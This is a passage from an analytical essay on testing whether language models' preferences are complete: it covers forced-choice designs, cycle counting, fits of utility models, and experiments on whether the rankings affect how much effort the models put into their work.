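| x against y with a forced answer | splits, or follows a fixed rule | may reliably pick one |
| x against y with a price for declining | may still decline | depends on how strong the caution is |

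Easy pairs must come from the same topic as the hard ones. A model that readily picks a salary of $61,000 over $60,000 might still refuse to choose between 1,000 lives and ten. Its answers about jobs therefore would not show whether its neutrality about lives came from caution. The tester should mix easy and hard pairs in random order and give them the same instructions. If the model declines to choose on 60% of the hard pairs and 55% of the easy ones, most of its neutral answers have little to do with gaps in its preferences.

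Testers need to vary the wording of both the question and the neutral answer. They can call the neutral answer "no ranking", "cannot compare" or "neither is better and they are not equal", and change which letter labels it. They can also ask which of two outcomes the model would bring about instead of which has more value. A model with a gap in its preferences should keep giving the neutral answer after these changes, unlike one that favors a particular phrase or letter. But a model that is cautious about the topic may also keep giving it, so stable answers are not sufficient evidence of a gap.

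A tester can also ask about the same pair in separate conversations, with and without the option to decline. If the model always declines when it can but picks x in 95% of forced answers across orders and wordings, something about the options leads it to pick x. The model may have a preference that it withholds, or it may be applying a rule that it uses only when it has to choose. If the forced answers split evenly instead, a withheld preference is less likely, and the tester can go on to distinguish indifference from incomparability.

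It is harder to set a price for declining for a model than for a person. A model does not receive the salary in job x, so deducting $1,000 only changes the text of an imagined outcome. The deduction can still work as a price within the test if the model reliably picks x over the same job with $1,000 less, and does the same for y. The tester can then offer the coin flip with $1,000 already deducted from both salaries, which makes declining an outcome that the model can compare with the others.

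A tester could use work as a more tangible penalty for declining to choose. The tester could give the model choices between real tasks, like those in Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' experiment, to find one it regularly avoids, then require that task whenever the model declines. However, the evidence that the task is a penalty would come from forced choices, so it would have the same weaknesses as they do.

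A penalty announced in the instructions, such as "declining loses one point", is the least informative kind. The model may treat it as an order to answer, and a drop in neutral answers would then measure obedience. To check for this, the tester can announce the same penalty on pairs where declining is correct, such as two bundles that a stated ranking does not order. If the model stops declining there too, the penalty has suppressed correct answers as well as cautious ones.

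## Checking confident answers for coherence and for effects on behaviour

A model can be 100% confident in every answer without ranking the options. If a programmer tosses a coin once for each pair of options and hard-codes the results as a model's answers, the model will always give the same answer to a pair, in either order. A tester can find the fault in these answers only by looking at three options together. Options x, y and z form three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are eight equally likely patterns of answers.

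| x or y | y or z | z or x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | cycle |
| x | y | x | x, y, z |
| x | z | x | x, z, y |
| x | z | z | z, x, y |
| y | y | x | y, x, z |
| y | y | z | y, z, x |
| y | z | z | z, y, x |
| y | z | x | cycle |

Two of the eight patterns are cycles, so about a quarter of the model's triads (sets of three options) are cyclic. With 500 outcomes, that would be about 5.2 million of the 20.7 million triads. Confidence is measured on one pair at a time, so it can't detect these cycles. A tester who reports confidence should therefore also report a transitivity check.

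### Counting cycles

If every pair has a clear winner, the tester can count cycles without examining each triad. In a transitive triad one option beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. An option that wins w of its comparisons beats both members of w(w − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of cycles among n options is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over all the options. Take the earlier agent that fills its gaps among four jobs by no consistent rule. Job y⁺ wins three comparisons and the other jobs win one each, so the sum is 3. Four jobs form four triads, which leaves one cycle.

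The formula also gives the maximum number of cycles, which occurs when all options win equally often. For 500 outcomes, the maximum is 25.15% of triads, so the hard-coded coin tosses are almost as cyclic as a full set of answers can be.

Some cycles come from noise. Suppose an agent with a transitive ranking picks x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% of the time and x over z 69% of the time, as an equal-variance Thurstonian model would predict. With 20 answers per pair, and a coin toss to settle ties, the majority winners form a cycle about 6% of the time. Cycles are evidence against transitivity only if there are more of them than noise would produce, which a tester can estimate by simulating answers from a fitted Thurstonian model and counting the cycles.

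### The cycle rates for GPT-4o and for random answers

Mazeika and colleagues sampled triads from their preference data and report a "log probability of cycles" of −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for a program that answers at random. The logarithms are base 10, as the axis of their plot shows, so the probabilities are 2.5% and 32.8%.

The 2.5% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the rate drops below 1% for the largest models. On the plot, 1% corresponds to −2, and GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the experiment, is well above that. Another model may have had a lower rate, since −2 is the lowest value marked on the plot. Mazeika and colleagues made the same claim in the February 2025 version, which did not include the figures for GPT-4o and the random program.

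The figure for random answers, 32.8%, is odd too, because fair coin tosses with a clear winner for every pair should produce cycles in 25% of triads. Both versions of the paper refer to an appendix for the counting method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in one version and limitations in the other, and neither explains the method. The treatment of ties could make a large difference, because twenty coin tosses split 10 to 10 about 18% of the time. Random answers produce cycles in 40% of triads if a tied pair can serve as a link in either direction, and in 14% if tied pairs can't be part of a cycle. Neither rule gives 32.8%, so the figure must reflect some other rule, the way the pairs were chosen, or a small sample of triads.

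The rule for handling ties matters for completeness because when a model picks the same position in both orders, averaging its answers gives a tie. If ties can't be part of a cycle, the transitivity check leaves out exactly the pairs on which the model showed no preference.

Even taken at face value, a cycle rate of 2.5% is compatible with gaps in a model's preferences. Suppose a model has a ranking but gives a fixed arbitrary answer on some share of pairs, spread evenly over the ranking. Half of these answers will go against the ranking by chance. If f is the share of all pairs answered against the ranking, a triad is cyclic with probability f(1 − f). A cycle rate of 2.5% then gives an f of about 2.5%, so the model would be answering about 5% of pairs arbitrarily.

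Gaps are unlikely to be spread evenly, though. A model may rank curing a disease above receiving a mug but have no ranking among a hundred kinds of mug. Suppose it sorts 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100 and ranks every outcome in a higher tier above every outcome in a lower one. For each pair within a tier, it picks an answer arbitrarily and always repeats it. Cycles can arise only among three outcomes from the same tier, because an outcome from another tier either beats both of the others or loses to both. Only 3.9% of triads lie within one tier and a quarter of these are cyclic, so cycles make up just under 1% of all triads. This model would meet the standard that the paper claims for the largest models, even though it has no ranking for 19.8% of pairs.

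### What a good utility fit shows

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether fitted utilities predict which option a model prefers in pairs left out of the fitting. GPT-4o preferred the option with the higher utility in 92.0% of these pairs. For random answers the figure was 50.3%, as expected, since one random answer does not help to predict another. They argue that random answers about a large set of outcomes are extremely unlikely to produce a good fit.

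This rules out an arbitrary arrangement like the one at the start of this section, but it is still consistent with a partial ranking whose gaps have been filled in. For the model with five tiers, utilities could predict nearly all the pairs from different tiers and half of those within a tier, or about 90% of all pairs.

| Agent | Confidence | Cyclic triads | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
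| tosses a coin for every answer (reported) | 58.7% | 32.8% | 50.3% |
| fixed arbitrary answer to every pair | 100% | 25% | about 50% |
| five tiers, fixed arbitrary answers within each | 100% | 1.0% | about 90% |
| five tiers, a coin toss for every answer within each | 92% | about 1% | about 90% |
| partial ranking, gaps filled by a transitive rule | 100% | 0% | close to 100% |
| GPT-4o (reported) | 90.3% | 2.5% | 92.0% |

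GPT-4o's results resemble those of the models with tiers, but a complete ranking with noise could produce similar numbers. The agent that fills gaps in its preferences by a transitive rule is the hardest to detect. Szpilrajn's theorem shows that such a rule always exists, and this agent scores better than GPT-4o on all three measures.

A check with lotteries has the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The mismatch shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −87.4%. When the model had to infer the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election, the correlation was −67.6%. This is evidence that stronger models treat risk more as expected-utility theory requires. But an agent that is unsure whether an hour of free time is worth $1,000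 or $2,000 could settle every choice it is undecided about by valuing the hour at $1,500. Its utility for a gamble would then equal the average exactly, even though its preferences were incomplete.

### Fitting a rival model that permits gaps

The average utilities in a Thurstonian model put all the options in one order, so completeness is an assumption of the model. If the fit is poor, something in the model is wrong, perhaps transitivity or the form of the noise. If the fit is good, a model without the assumption might fit even better. Testing the axiom this way requires fitting a rival model to the same answers:

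1. Collect repeated answers on a set that includes small improvements, such as jobs x, x⁺, y and y⁺, and set aside a random tenth of the pairs.
2. Fit a Thurstonian model to the remaining pairs.
3. Fit a rival that gives each option two scores. If both scores favour the same option, the rival predicts that it wins nearly always. If the scores disagree, the rival predicts an even split.
4. Compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers on the pairs set aside.

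One model has a mean and a variance for each outcome, and the other has two scores for each outcome. With 500 outcomes, each has about 1,000 parameters, so neither has much of an advantage in flexibility. Other models could use more scores, or predict a lean towards one option when the scores disagree.

The comparison should use probabilities because accuracy discards too much information. Suppose x⁺ beats x and y⁺ beats y 99% of the time, while every comparison between a version of x and a version of y splits evenly. A Thurstonian model with equal variances fits these six pairs best by predicting 74.5% for x⁺ over x, y⁺ over y, x⁺ over y and y⁺ over x. The first two predictions count as fully correct under an accuracy score. But 20 straight wins for x⁺ over x are about 290 times as likely under the rival's prediction of 99% as under the Thurstonian model's 74.5%, and a 10–10 split between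 x⁺ and y is about 16 times as likely under the rival's prediction of 50%. Letting the variances differ would improve the Thurstonian model's fit, but the rival would still fit better because independent draws can't reproduce this pattern.

Neither result would be conclusive. The rival could do better just because the noise is correlated, as when two similar jobs are easy to compare, so the tester would need the controls described for the small-improvement test. The Thurstonian model could do better even if the language model has gaps in its preferences, because if the language model fills those gaps by a transitive rule, its answers fit a single scale perfectly.

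Mazeika and colleagues compare the fit for language models' answers with the fit for random answers, but do not report an alternative that allows gaps in preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* comes closer to testing for gaps, since it compares a single ranking with a mixture of several. Disagreement between rankings is a natural way to represent a gap, but in the mixture each answer still comes from a complete ranking.

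### Transitivity in other tests

Cycle rates are hard to compare between experiments because researchers use different denominators. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity score, for example, is a share of chains of two wins (x over y and y over z), not of triads. A transitive triad contains one such chain and a cycle contains three, so random answers score 50% although only 25% of random triads are cyclic. If c is the share of cyclic triads, and every chain counts equally, the share of chains that the third comparison contradicts is

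3c/(1 + 2c).

GPT-4o's rate of 2.5% thus corresponds to about 7% contradictions, or a transitivity score of 93%. The same model scored 100% in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. The lowest score there was 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which corresponds to cycles in about 5% of triads.

Much of the difference probably comes from the options. Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by two numbers, so any fixed formula that combines them into one score gives transitive answers. There is no such formula for a list that mixes kayaks with asteroid impacts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which covered subjects such as jokes and moral dilemmas, found more intransitivity than a single noisy ranking would produce. A low cycle rate on one subject is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another, and the newer results do not support a general claim that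 capable models have stopped producing cycles.

### From choices to work

A ranking that passes these checks may still affect only what the model chooses when someone asks it to. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models also work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and with at least 88.9% accuracy for every combination of model and domain.

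Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve. Within a religion, species or country, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved (average rank correlation 0.9998), so the simple rule "more lives are better" settles many of the comparisons in these domains. The models also passed transitivity checks, although Zhou and Ackerman don't report how often preferences formed cycles.

Two features of the procedure limit what the fit can show about completeness. The researchers set the temperature to 0, where Mazeika and colleagues had used 1, so repeating a question could not show how close a choice was. They also counted half a vote for each option when a model gave no usable answer. A refusal to rank two outcomes therefore counted as a tie, which the utility model could treat as indifference.

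These data would still suit a test for gaps in the models' preferences. The outcomes include different numbers of lives within each group, so saving more giraffes is an improvement on saving fewer, and the high rank correlation shows that the models' choices reflect this. A tester could apply the small-improvement test to outcomes from two groups that tie, but with steps as large as 2 animals to 60, the test would detect only wide gaps.

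In the experiments on behaviour, the models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison used two prompts for the same task, one promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promise, and they saw each pair in both orders.

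There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in all. If the rankings had motivated the models, the texts written for the preferred outcomes should have won more often. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the comparisons, and the texts for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the rest (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The advantage was not statistically reliable in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

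A null result could mean that the judges can't tell good work from bad, or that the models can't improve their writing on request. Zhou and Ackerman checked both possibilities by changing other parts of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | Reliable effects, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 |
| an appeal to make the greatest effort | 76.8% | 25 |
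| "world-class" instead of "skilled" as a description of the model | 61.2% | 10 |
| a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | not summarised as a count |

The models could therefore write better, and the judges noticed when they did. The texts written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than the ordinary texts, with a win rate of 48.6%. Texts written after an appeal to effort had beaten those same ordinary texts, so the models writing for high-ranked outcomes were not already writing as well as they could. Turning on reasoning for the essays did not change the result, and a wider difference in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably increase the win rate. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none.

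The results for harmful outcomes, however, show that the sponsor's promise of what it would fund could affect the writing. The researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the analysis. The models may have written worse because they disliked the outcome, or because harmful text in a prompt triggers a trained reluctance.

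The contrast between high and low outcomes was also fairly mild. In three of the four domains, even an outcome from the bottom third saved at least one life, so a model that cared about the result had a reason to write well under both prompts. Zhou and Ackerman partly address this by comparing high-ranked outcomes with a competition that promised nothing, and they again found no reliable gain from greater utility. They did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

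### What an inert ranking means for completeness

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences act as incentives or affect its behaviour in other contexts. Whether this weakens a claim of complete preferences depends on what counts as a preference. If preferences are judgements about which outcome is better, a model could have a complete set of them without ever making an effort to bring about the outcomes it prefers, because the completeness axiom doesn't require effort.

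The result is a more serious problem if a preference is supposed to be a disposition that guides what the model does. The behaviourist defence of forced choices works only if the same pattern appears in the model's trades, work and refusals. If the ranking appears only in answers to "A or B" questions, the evidence supports only the claim that those answers form a complete ranking, and the format helped to produce that completeness by requiring an answer for every pair. Mahajan and colleagues found that a model's stated values can differ from the values behind its choices in dilemmas, which is another reason not to assume that a ranking found in answers also guides behaviour.

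A defender of the rankings can reply that a model may have a preference that gives it only a weak incentive. Someone who always prefers tea to coffee may not write a better essay when offered a cup of tea. Effort measures how much an outcome matters compared with everything else that influences the work, and developers train models to do a task well whatever the stakes. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the task. On this view, the experiment shows that the preferences are too weak to change the quality of the writing or have no way to affect it.

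Some evidence supports this reply. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared the answers with utilities estimated from forced choices. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The rankings seem to hold in other situations where a model chooses or recommends an outcome, but to have little effect on how well it performs tasks.

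But neither the tea drinker nor the donation advice shows that the ranking is complete, because a rule for filling gaps could also carry over from one kind of question to another. A model that picks the larger number whenever it has no ranking might do so in an "A or B" question, in advice to a donor and in a list of paintings with prices.

A more informative experiment would give a model the ordinary task of directing a fixed sum to one of two projects, with equal effort either way and no question about its preferences. The tester would compare these decisions with the model's forced choices, separately for pairs that differ on one criterion and pairs that involve a trade-off. If the decisions matched on both kinds of pair, the ranking would hold outside the forced-choice format, although the model could still be following a rule that works in both settings. If they matched only on the pairs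 that differ on one criterion, despite high confidence in each setting, the forced answers on the trade-offs would probably reflect the format more than a settled comparison.
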